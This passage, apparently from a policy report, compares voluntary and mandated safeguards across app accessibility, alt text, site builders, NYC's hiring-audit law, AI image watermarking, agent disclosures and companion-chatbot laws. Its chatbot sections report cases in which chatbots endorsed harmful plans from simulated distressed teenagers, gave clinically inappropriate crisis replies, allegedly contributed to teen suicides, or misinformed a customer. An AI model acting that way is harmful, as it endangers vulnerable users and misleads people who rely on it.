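These audits looked at each app once. To see whether apps improve, Fok and colleagues followed 312 of the most downloaded free apps from December 2019 to March 2021. Roughly once a month, a program explored each app on a real phone for up to two hours, pressing whatever it could and recording the label on every image that a screen reader would stop at. On average, 55.6% of these images had no label on at least one of the screens where they appeared. That probably understates the problem across all apps, because the researchers had to leave out apps that gave screen readers almost no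 information, including many games.

Labelling did not detectably improve overall during the 16 months. The share of Image Buttons without labels fell from 47.3% to 39.1%, but labelling of the more common general image type did not improve. Developers added labels to only 169 existing elements and removed them from 38. New elements lacked labels about as often as old ones (53.1% against 53.9%).

The histories of individual apps suggest why. The property company Zillow repaired most of the missing labels in two of its apps in a single month, probably by correcting code the apps shared. This was unusual, and developers more often fixed a few buttons without fixing others on the same screen. The shopping app SHEIN labelled at least 21 elements over the winter of 2020–21 but still had 43 unlabelled ones in March, more than when the study began. Amazon's Prime Video app had a labelled pause button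 in March 2020 and an unlabelled one in May, with no visible change except a slight difference in size. The developers of these apps evidently knew how to write a label, but they don't seem to have routinely checked that every button had one.

About 9% of screens could be reached only by pressing at least one unlabelled image, so a single missing label could block access to a whole part of an app.

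Apps with more than 500 million downloads had fewer missing labels, but below that level the number of downloads made no detectable difference. Google had made 18 of the 43 apps in the top group, so the result may reflect Google's practices more than popularity. Apps from Google and Microsoft had significantly fewer missing labels than those from Adobe, Amazon, Facebook and Yahoo. Google and Microsoft both make operating systems with screen readers, and both sell to federal agencies that are supposed to ask for accessible products. But Adobe and Amazon sell to those agencies too, so purchasing rules can't be the whole explanation. Good labelling did not require the resources of a very large company, since 30 of the 62 apps with almost no missing labels came from 30 other organisations.

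### Image descriptions on Twitter

Twitter, now called X, let users add descriptions to their images from March 2016, but only if they first ticked a box in the accessibility settings. The American Foundation for the Blind welcomed the feature and asked on launch day that it be turned on by default.

Two years later, Gleason, Carrington and colleagues (2019), in *It's almost like they're trying to hide it*, collected 1.09 million tweets with images. Only 1,144 of them, or 0.1%, had a description. Most Twitter users are private individuals, so prominent accounts are a better comparison with businesses. Of the 50 most followed accounts, many of them run by professionals, only three had ever used the feature. One was Twitter's own account, which had described 5 of the 44 images it had posted since the feature was introduced. Of 577 accounts linked to members of Congress, 42 had used it at least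 once.

Even users who had turned on the hidden setting described only about half of their images, after the researchers excluded automated accounts. The descriptions they did write were usually good. Of the 20 users interviewed, 12 said they meant to describe every image but forgot, were in a hurry, or were posting several tweets in a row. Half of the 20 knew of no blind followers, and 11 had never heard from a blind person about their descriptions, so they had almost no sign that the effort mattered.

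Twitter removed the setting on 27 May 2020, allowing anyone to add a description, according to Lireo's *10 Things to Know About Twitter's Alternative Text for Images*. Social Media Today describes a "+ALT" button that appeared on the image itself. In 2022 Twitter added a badge marking images that had descriptions, and a reminder for users about to post an image without one. The reminder was off by default, which TechRadar's *Twitter is improving its accessibility features* called "baffling". It would mostly have reached people who already cared enough to look for it. Twitter's announcement gave no figures on whether it worked.

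Srivatsan, Florez and colleagues found in *Alt-Text with Context* (2023) that as many as 98% of images had no description even after the feature became widely available. If about 2% had one, that was roughly twenty times the share in 2018. The comparison is rough because one study counted images and the other counted tweets, and more people may have learned about descriptions in the meantime. Making the feature visible still seems to have helped, though nearly all images remained without descriptions.

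Image descriptions are much more common on Bluesky, a newer social network. *Image descriptions on Bluesky* (Digital Seams, 2025) found them on 19.9% of 2.85 million image posts from one week in July 2025. Bluesky shows the description field to everyone and has an optional setting that requires a description before an image can be posted. But the site's design can't explain the whole difference, because the two networks attract different people and the counts were made seven years apart. Digital Seams suspected that Bluesky's users were already more inclined to write descriptions.

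A platform can also describe images itself, without any effort from the people who post them. Facebook and Instagram were already using image recognition in 2018 to tag every uploaded picture, though blind users trusted the results less than good human descriptions. *Twitter A11y* (Gleason, Pavel and colleagues, 2019) describes a browser extension that turned the text in screenshots into descriptions for screen readers and found descriptions in other ways. In the timelines of 50 blind users, its automatic methods raised the share of images with a description from 2.6% to 25.6%. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, but software can still only infer why somebody posted a picture.

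Users and outside programmers also depend on the platform's continued support. Accessible Social, a guide to accessible posting, reports that X's restrictions on outside software shut down several accessibility bots and that advertisers on X cannot add descriptions to their adverts.

### Templates and site builders

Many website owners never write the code of their pages. They choose a site-building tool and a template, and whatever faults or good practices these contain appear on the owner's site by default. WebAIM's 2025 scan found large differences between tools:

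| Tool | Home pages in the sample | Average errors per page |
|---|---|---|
| Divi (add-on for WordPress) | 8,672 | 27.6 |
| Webflow | 10,277 | 28.4 |
| WordPress | 241,401 | 50.0 |
| Elementor (add-on for WordPress) | 51,205 | 51.1 |
| WPBakery (add-on for WordPress) | 17,576 | 63.5 |
| Shopify | 28,181 | 69.6 |
| WooCommerce (shop add-on for WordPress) | 26,349 | 75.6 |
| Magento | 8,623 | 85.4 |

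These error counts don't show that a shop could halve its errors by moving from Shopify to Webflow. Shopify hosts shops, and its sites did about as well as shopping sites in general, which averaged 71.2 errors. WooCommerce runs on WordPress, yet its pages had 50% more errors than WordPress pages in general, probably in part because they are shops. Platforms may also attract different users, such as designers with big budgets or hobbyists. HTTP Archive found that Wix and Shopify were almost absent from the 10,000 busiest sites. WebAIM warns that extra errors on pages using a technology can't always be blamed on the technology.

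Platform rankings also depend on the test. *The State of Web Accessibility in 2026* (2026), by Accessibility Checker, which sells accessibility software, rated 15.4% of Shopify sites and 3.3% of Webflow sites compliant, the reverse of WebAIM's order.

The three page-building add-ons for WordPress make a somewhat fairer comparison, since they all run on the same base. Their averages still range from 27.6 to 63.5. The tools themselves may cause this difference, but the add-ons also have different customers, which could explain it. A convincing test would compare the same sites before and after a tool's maker changed its templates.

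Changes over time give better evidence for the effect of defaults. In the annual scans, the share of home pages that fail to state their language has fallen much faster than the share with a missing image description. A template can set the language once, so many of the owners whose pages now state it probably never thought about it.

The same pattern appears in a feature that marks where a page's main content begins, so that screen-reader users can jump to it. WebAIM found it on 23.5% of home pages in 2019 and 42.6% in 2025. A template spreads a feature only if its maker includes it. "Skip" links also belong in a template, but they rose only from 9.6% to 15.3%.

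Supplied components can also make a site less accessible. Amjad, Danish and colleagues (2024), in *Accessibility Issues in Ad-Driven Web Applications*, studied leading news and media websites by loading each one with and without an ad blocker. Adverts increased the number of accessibility violations on 67% of the sites. One Alaskan news site had 126 violations without adverts and 279 with them. Publishers can't inspect the adverts in advance, because the advertising company chooses them when a visitor arrives, and several common scanners leave adverts out of their results. An AI deployer that adds a vendor's component to a product could likewise introduce faults that its own tests don't cover.

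### Phones with a screen reader included

Platforms have a better record on accessibility than the businesses that build on them. Apple included its screen reader, VoiceOver, in the iPhone 3GS in 2009, and Google released TalkBack for Android the same year. Neither company waited for a law that specified a screen reader. Until then, blind people often had to buy separate screen reader software for their phones, and that software could cost a few hundred dollars. Building the feature into every device removed the extra purchase, as the caption chip had done in televisions.

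Apple was under some pressure from the law and from advocates, however. Since 1996 American law has required makers of telephone equipment to make it accessible where this is "readily achievable". In 2008, after talks with the National Federation of the Blind and the Massachusetts attorney general, Apple agreed to make its iTunes software accessible. Neither the law nor the advocates required Apple to put a full screen reader on a touchscreen. But Apple already had one for its computers, and it could spread the cost of adapting it over millions of phones. App makers have much less work to do, but they also get less credit for it.

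### Video games

Large video games are a stronger example of voluntary adoption. *The Last of Us Part II*, which the Sony-owned studio Naughty Dog released in 2020, had more than 60 accessibility settings, including spoken menus, a high-contrast display and sound cues that allowed some blind people to finish the game. American law doesn't require settings like these, though it has covered chat between players since a waiver for games expired at the end of 2018. In 2011 a federal appeals court rejected a visually impaired player's ADA claim against Sony.

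Individuals did much to bring accessibility options to large studios' games. Josh Straub, a disabled games reviewer, told Naughty Dog that he had been unable to finish one of its earlier games because a scene required rapid button presses. The studio added options for such scenes to its next big title, and later hired disabled consultants, including the blind player Brandon Cole, to advise on *The Last of Us Part II*. Competition also helped, since reviewers praised the settings and other large studios advertised their own. Many of the options also appeal to players without disabilities. Ubisoft reported that about 60% of players turned subtitles on in *Assassin's Creed Origins*, where they were off by default. In the next game, subtitles were on by default, and about 95% of players left them on.

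In March 2025 the Entertainment Software Association, the trade body for the American video game industry, announced the Accessible Games Initiative, a set of 24 labels for features such as narrated menus and large subtitles. Electronic Arts, Google, Microsoft, Nintendo of America and Ubisoft were among the companies behind it. Each label has published criteria, so disabled customers can check whether a game has the features they need before buying it. Companies choose whether to use the labels, and the scheme doesn't require them to add any features. It may still encourage them to add some, because customers can notice a missing label more easily than a missing setting.

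These are mostly the industry's richest companies, and a blockbuster's budget can cover a few dozen settings, so their example is weak evidence about small studios. It does show that businesses will sometimes go far beyond their legal duties when customers can see the feature and reviewers reward it. Shopping apps lack that incentive to label their buttons, because reviewers don't write about unlabelled ones.

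### Code written by AI

AI coding tools could in principle remove much of the work, since a model can label a button when it creates it. Tests in 2025 had mixed results. *Human or LLM?* (Suh et al., 2025) compared web code written by the language models GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder with code written by people. The models' code was often more accessible, especially in colour contrast and image descriptions, but the models had more trouble with ARIA code.

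Accessibility also depends on how developers use the tool. Mowar and colleagues (*CodeA11y*, 2025) watched 16 developers without accessibility training build web pages with an AI assistant. The developers didn't ask for accessible code, skipped manual steps such as replacing placeholder descriptions, and couldn't tell whether the result was accessible.

Models have become far more capable since those tests, and a newer one may well write better labels. The makers of coding tools can also have their products add labels by default, much as a template comes with a language already set. This would reach developers who have never heard of WCAG, but it would not by itself give the model facts that only the site's owner knows, such as why a photograph is on the page.

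Missing labels may also affect AI systems directly. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) examines the collections of app screens that researchers use to build computer-use agents, AI systems that operate software for a person. It treats missing labels as a flaw in the training data as well as a barrier to disabled people. If customers start sending such agents to shop for them, and the agents rely on labels to find the right button, shops will have a commercial reason to write labels, one they lacked when only blind customers needed them.

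## New York City's hiring-algorithm law: a direct test on AI deployers

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates AI deployers directly, so evidence from it doesn't depend on an analogy with websites or television. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to make hiring or promotion decisions have had to commission a yearly bias audit of each tool. Most employers rent these tools from a vendor, so the employer is the deployer and the vendor is usually the developer. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes New York City as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

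### What employers must do

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and, after two postponements, set out the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on the jobs section of its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice to candidates must explain how to request another selection process if one is available, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

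An independent auditor is one that did not help build the tool and has no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. Employers can share an audit of the same tool if each one contributes its own hiring data or has never used the tool.

Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law gives rejected applicants no right to sue over violations, and it places no duties on vendors, partly because many are based outside the city.

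### The impact ratio

The auditor has to compare how different groups fare, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The central figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give a simple example:

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
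|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 = 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 |

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method may be discriminatory. The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.8. If 39 women had advanced instead of 40, it would have been 0.78.

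Ratios for small groups can swing widely. In one of the department's worked examples, 7 of 17 Native American women advanced, compared with 215 of 412 white men, for a ratio of 0.79. If one more woman had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women did. This avoids some meaningless figures, but an audit may then include no information about how a tool treats the smallest groups.

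Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Another of the department's examples is a "culture fit" score with a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might violate other discrimination laws.

### A search of 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. The students searched each employer's website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed for up to 30 minutes, without applying for a job. The researchers checked the students' findings and invited employers to correct mistakes.

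| Employers | Number searched | Audit found | Notice found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents.

About 5% of the employers had posted an audit, but this is a poor estimate for the whole city. Most of the sample came from companies that hire Cornell graduates or run large internship programmes. The researchers also added employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot search, which probably raised the share. On the other hand, the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies, and they may have missed documents in obscure places, such as a website's footer or a list of frequently asked questions.

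### Why a missing audit proves little

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the department's rule, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

Suppose two employers rent the same software to score résumés. The first gives the score 40% of the weight in its decision and gives an interview and a work sample 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score 30%, the interview 40% and the work sample 30%, so it doesn't. The two could have the same applicants, and nobody outside either company could tell which one needed an audit.

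Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it. An employer without a published audit might not use a hiring algorithm, or might have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that its tool is exempt. It might also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or withholding an unfavourable audit. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

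Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied audits that the students had missed. One employer said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but avoided using them for jobs in New York City because of the law.

That last reply suggests some of the missing audits could be a sign of success. An employer that drops a tool, or gives its score less weight than an interview, has reduced the software's influence over hiring, which may be what the law's supporters wanted. But an employer could also change the official weights while its recruiters kept following the score.

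The exemption was controversial before the law took effect. *Auditing Work* (Lara Groves, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reviewed public comments on the rules and found that civil society groups often wanted to remove the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep it, and it stayed. Interviewees who knew the drafting process said that vendors and large employers had lobbied for a narrower definition.

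### Why clients buy audits and sometimes hide them

Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists between July and December 2023. Clients often began by asking whether an audit was worth the money, since they might be able to argue that the law didn't cover them. Those who went ahead sometimes couldn't get the necessary data because the vendor held it and was worried about trade secrets or sensitive information. Only the employer had a legal duty. One auditor called vendor cooperation "one of the biggest obstacles" to complying.

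Some clients also resisted the results. One auditor compared their reactions to the stages of grief, beginning with the belief that they must have supplied the wrong data. Another described clients who collected no data on sex or ethnicity and concluded that their tools could not be biased. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women.

Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit. This can make financial sense because a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more than the fines. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, and only if the city acts. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

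The published results are consistent with employers hiding bad ones, but they don't prove it. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, while auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. In a larger collection, Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits, so some employers evidently do publish unflattering figures. That percentage can be high even when few ratios are low, because an audit can contain more than a dozen ratios.

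Auditors have a commercial interest in stricter rules, which may influence their criticism of the law. Several also said the law had given companies a reason to adopt broader checks on their AI systems, and one said it had prompted clients to think about responsible AI.

### The quality of published audits

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year searching for audits and found 44 reports published by early November 2024, covering 116 separate audits. Some came from vendors. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry survey suggests that more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap doesn't measure violations.

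Some employers seem to have stopped after one audit. An employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year, but the researchers could find 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The employers behind the other 12 may have stopped using the tool, skipped the audit or posted the new report somewhere hard to find.

Employers must also state when they began using the tool, but the researchers could not find this date for 86% of the audits. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. If those applicants fared differently, the true ratios could be well above or below the published ones.

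The rule allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too little real data. About 16% of reports relied on test data, and in some of these the figures had no clear connection to how the tool treats people. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores should favour no group, so a good ratio from such a test is not evidence that the tool treats groups equally.

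### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The office called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department relied mainly on complaints but received almost none. A technology company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports two complaints in two years. Part of the problem was the city's telephone hotline. When the Comptroller's staff called it to report problems with hiring tools, operators misrouted 75% of the calls. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer being reported.

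The department had also reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence and how the company posted the results. Several could concern the same company, so fewer than 17 companies may have been breaking the law.

How the department chose the companies is more informative than the disagreement about them. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department took them from lists of employers whose published audits researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had found. The department therefore checked employers that had at least tried to comply and overlooked those that had published nothing.

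Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so stands to gain from tougher enforcement. They report that the department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. The department promised to handle complaints better, consult the city's technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

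The department cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is a weak defence, because its methods were unlikely to find such evidence. The Comptroller's staff also concluded that the law allows the department to look for violations on its own initiative, whereas Wright and colleagues had read it as giving no such power.

### Enforcement in 2026

When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law. The department has since become more assertive in general. *Don't Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 note by the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Sam Levine, the department's commissioner since early 2026, previously ran consumer protection at the FTC. WilmerHale names algorithmic decision-making as one of his early priorities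 and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

More staff and a tougher commissioner could change what employers expect, but they are not yet evidence that more employers commission audits. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still presented the Comptroller's review as the key recent development under Local Law 144. Repeating the Cornell search would show whether more employers now publish audits, but not how many should have published them.

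### Audits that no law required

A few audits predate the duty or go beyond it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) cites a 2021 academic case study in which Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues audited software for screening candidates. Of the first 19 audits that Lara Groves and colleagues found after the law took effect, 5 came from vendors that had no duty to publish. One employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

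Vendors' audits are voluntary only in a limited sense, because the law created much of the demand for them. Customers in New York needed audits, so a vendor that already had one could use it to win business. Nobody appears to have counted how many employers published bias audits before the law or outside the city, so the mandate's effect cannot be calculated. The small number found inside the city suggests that voluntary publication is rare elsewhere, unless companies outside New York are more willing to publish because they face less scrutiny.

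### A duty that outsiders cannot check

In the Cornell study, 5% of employers had a published audit, and roughly 5% of home pages pass an automated accessibility scan. These figures mean very different things, because the scan checked every home page for faults, while many of the employers may have had no duty to publish an audit.

Complaints also work less well for hiring tools than for websites. A blind customer can tell when a button has no label, but a rejected applicant usually doesn't know whether software scored her, how much the score counted or how other groups fared. The notice is supposed to tell her about the tool, but employers that consider themselves exempt don't send one, so the people best placed to complain are applicants to employers that already comply.

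American federal agencies also face little enforcement of their accessibility duties, but they can't avoid those duties by describing a website as a minor part of their work. Wright and colleagues suggest a similar approach for hiring tools. The law would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Employers would then find it harder to exempt themselves by how they classify their tools. The city would still need to find out which employers use such systems, and vendors have customer lists but currently no duty to share them.

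## AI chatbots and content generators: what deployers have done so far

AI-generated pictures are much easier to check than hiring tools because anyone can save the file and look for a label or hidden mark, even if the company publishes nothing. Researchers did this in 2025, before EU law required such marks, so their results are close to a direct measure of what businesses do when no legal duty is in force. The evidence on chatbots is patchier and comes from test conversations, public documents and lawsuits.

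### Labels on AI images

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, generated at least two pictures with each of 50 widely used systems. One prompt was harmless, and the other asked for an obvious fake, usually Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They checked the pictures for two safeguards. One was a visible label in the picture, and the other was a machine-readable mark, which is information in the picture or its file that lets software recognise it as AI-generated.

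Ten of the 50 systems belonged to companies that had built their own model. The other 40 used a model built by someone else, and the deployers of 15 of those did not name the developer.

| Safeguard | Own model (10 systems) | Another's model (40 systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable mark | 8 | 6 |
| Machine-readable mark in some pictures only | 0 | 5 |
| Visible label, always applied | 2 | 2 |
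| Visible label that is optional or removable | 0 | 5 |

Even counting partial cases, only 28% of the systems built on someone else's model had a machine-readable mark, compared with 80% of those whose owners built the model themselves.

The deployers of some of the 11 marked systems in the larger group may not have chosen to add a mark. Six systems carried an invisible watermark from a code library that two developers of open models, Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, use in their own releases. None of the six firms disclosed the watermark, so they may have inherited it without knowing. Many other systems that used the same developers' models had no detectable mark, so a safeguard can also get lost between the developer and the finished product. Rijsbosch and colleagues recommend building more robust marks into the models, so that the mark stays unless a deployer removes it.

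Large companies also have their own reasons to mark pictures. Many run social networks or search engines and don't want them filled with generated images, and developers want to keep such images out of their training data. A firm that only sells an app has neither reason. The researchers think visible labels are rare because customers dislike them, not because they are costly or difficult to add. Three of the nine visible labels disappeared when the user paid for a subscription, so those labels also served to sell subscriptions.

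Companies that build their own models tend to be larger and better known, so size could explain part of the gap. The researchers could also have missed marks that only the company can detect. The AI Act had already passed in 2024, and if some firms were preparing for it, purely voluntary adoption would be lower than the study found.

### AI agents sold to businesses

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched for public information about 30 widely used AI agents, some of which fill in forms or update customer records. Nearly all of the agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so many of the companies selling them were deploying another company's model. These companies' customers then deploy the finished agents.

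For each agent the researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information, such as test results and protections against harmful actions.

| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety information missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications | 12 | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | 60% |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 66% |
| All | 30 | 56% |

Companies had published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and only three had documented testing by an outside party. For 21 agents, the researchers found no documentation of whether the agent tells people by default that it is an AI.

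Platforms for building workflow agents generally offer protections as optional modules and leave it to their business customers to tell the public about the AI. HubSpot's platform has one protective default, which requires a person to approve an agent's actions unless the customer changes the setting. However, agents that start automatically can run without approval.

The Index records what companies disclose about their agents. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so the Index could miss a good safeguard that a company never describes in public. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. The Index also can't show how many of HubSpot's customers leave the approval setting on.

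Surveys of businesses cover such choices directly, but they rely on managers' accounts of their own companies. In a McKinsey survey from July 2024, 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said that employees reviewed all of its output before use. A similar share said that employees checked no more than a fifth of it. Businesses now use AI far more widely and for longer tasks, so these figures may not reflect current practice.

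### Chatbots before the first state laws

A chatbot's response to a user in crisis is a safeguard that outsiders can test. Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, before any American state had a law in force on companion chatbots, which are designed for friendship, romance or role-play. One researcher posed as a teenager dealing with suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or substance use, and two paediatricians rated the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them.

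| Measure | 15 companion chatbots | 10 general assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Published a policy on self-harm | 47% | 100% |
| Reply was clinically appropriate | 22% | 83% |
| Recognised that the user needed more help | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the user to a specific service | 11% | 73% |

General assistants did fairly well without a specific duty to adopt safeguards, which counts against the idea that companies adopt them only under a mandate. However, the first lawsuits had already begun, and the best-known assistants come from large developers with a reputation to protect. The companion group performed much worse, but it doesn't consist purely of deployers, since some companion companies have trained their own models.

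*The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* describes a smaller test, of ten therapy and companion chatbots, that gives an idea of which safeguards companies had built. All ten responded immediately to an explicit mention of suicide or violence, but three missed an indirect mention, and the ten together endorsed almost a third of the harmful plans that the fictional teenagers described. Explicit statements are easier to recognise, and a chatbot's response to them is probably what a company is most likely to check before release.

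### Lawsuits over deaths and other harms

Two lawsuits did the most to bring the issue to public attention. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued in a Florida federal court Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI. She alleged that the app had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI for wrongful death over their son's conversations with ChatGPT.

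The companies announced several safeguards soon after lawsuits or legislation:

| Date | Event | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Same day: Character.AI announces changes to its models for minors and a reminder after an hour's use |
| December 2024 | Texas families sue Character Technologies | Same week: the company announces a separate model for teenagers |
| August 2025 | Raine's parents sue | A week later: OpenAI announces parental controls, released in late September |
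| October 2025 | California enacts its first companion-chatbot law | About two weeks later: Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s |

No company can build a new model for minors in a day, so Character.AI must have started some of this work before the first filing. The lawsuits may have brought the announcements forward without causing the safeguards. Press coverage came at almost the same time as the filings, so their effects are hard to separate. Both companies also had some safeguards already. Character.AI had recently added a message directing some users to a suicide prevention line, and ChatGPT already referred users to crisis services, although OpenAI acknowledged after the Raine filing that its safeguards had not always worked as intended.

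Character.AI went further than California's new law required when it decided to end open-ended chats for minors, but it was also defending itself against lawsuits from several grieving families.

No court has settled who is liable for what a chatbot writes. In Garcia's suit against Character.AI and Google, the judge declined to rule that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment, according to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026). By October 2025 no court had decided whether Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, also covers text written by an AI. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle suits by several families, so those cases won't produce a verdict.

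Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 new lawsuits against OpenAI on two days in October 2026, eight from state attorneys general. Florida had sued in June. California's courts are handling many of the earlier private suits in one coordinated proceeding. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced cases in October over the death of a 15-year-old and over harm to users' mental health.

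The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. The FTC's case against accessiBe was similar. Such cases punish misleading promises, so a business can reduce its legal risk by promising less, without adding any safeguards.

Character Technologies and OpenAI are developers that run their own products. They can change the model as well as the app, and they are prominent enough to attract lawyers and reporters. A shop that adds a vendor's chatbot to its website is in a different position, so these cases are weak evidence of what it would do.

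Air Canada is a closer example of a deployer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said, and ordered it to pay about C$812. The ruling shows that a business can't easily avoid liability for what its chatbot tells customers, but the sum is far smaller than the typical cost of an American website accessibility suit, and very few customers would hire a lawyer to recover it.

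### Laws on companion chatbots

New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025. Companies must make reasonable efforts to detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer users to crisis services. They must also tell users they are talking to an AI at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours in a long session. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

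California's first law, SB 243, followed in January 2026. California Legislature's *CA SB243* bars a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless its operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website and, from July 2027, report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Unlike New York's law, SB 243 lets people sue. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) puts the damages at $1,000 per violation or the actual loss, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. But only people injured by a violation can sue, so lawyers can't simply search for websites with no published protocol and sue each one.

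SB 243 applies to whoever makes the chatbot available in California. A small company that builds a companion app on another firm's model is therefore responsible for the crisis protocol, even if it can't change how the model was trained. The law exempts customer-service chatbots, so it doesn't apply to most of the shops, travel companies and dental practices that use AI to answer questions.

Other states have followed. By September 2026 twelve had passed such laws, and those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve require crisis protocols and a notice that the user is talking to an AI. All except Hawaii's exempt chatbots that serve business purposes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in state legislatures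 that year. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape such legislation so that it exempts some of their key products.

California has already tightened its rules with a second law, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", which the governor signed in September 2026 along with other children's online safety bills (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). From July 2027, operators that allow children to use their chatbots must assess risks before releasing a new chatbot and submit to independent audits (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). They must also turn off some features for children by default, including the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. The American Innovators Network objected that the costs would fall disproportionately on start-ups,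 according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill.

An operator can avoid most of these duties by identifying children and excluding them, which for a small app may well be cheaper than an audit. How well this protects children depends on the age check, and current checks are often weak. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), a comparison of six romantic AI platforms' policies, found that Replika and Nomi say their services are for adults but describe no way of detecting children. The Chinese platforms in the study use real-name verification, and one locks identified minors into a restricted mode until they turn 18. Under California's proposed rules on age checks, operators could no longer rely on a line in the terms of service or a user's stated age.

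### Whether the laws have changed chatbots

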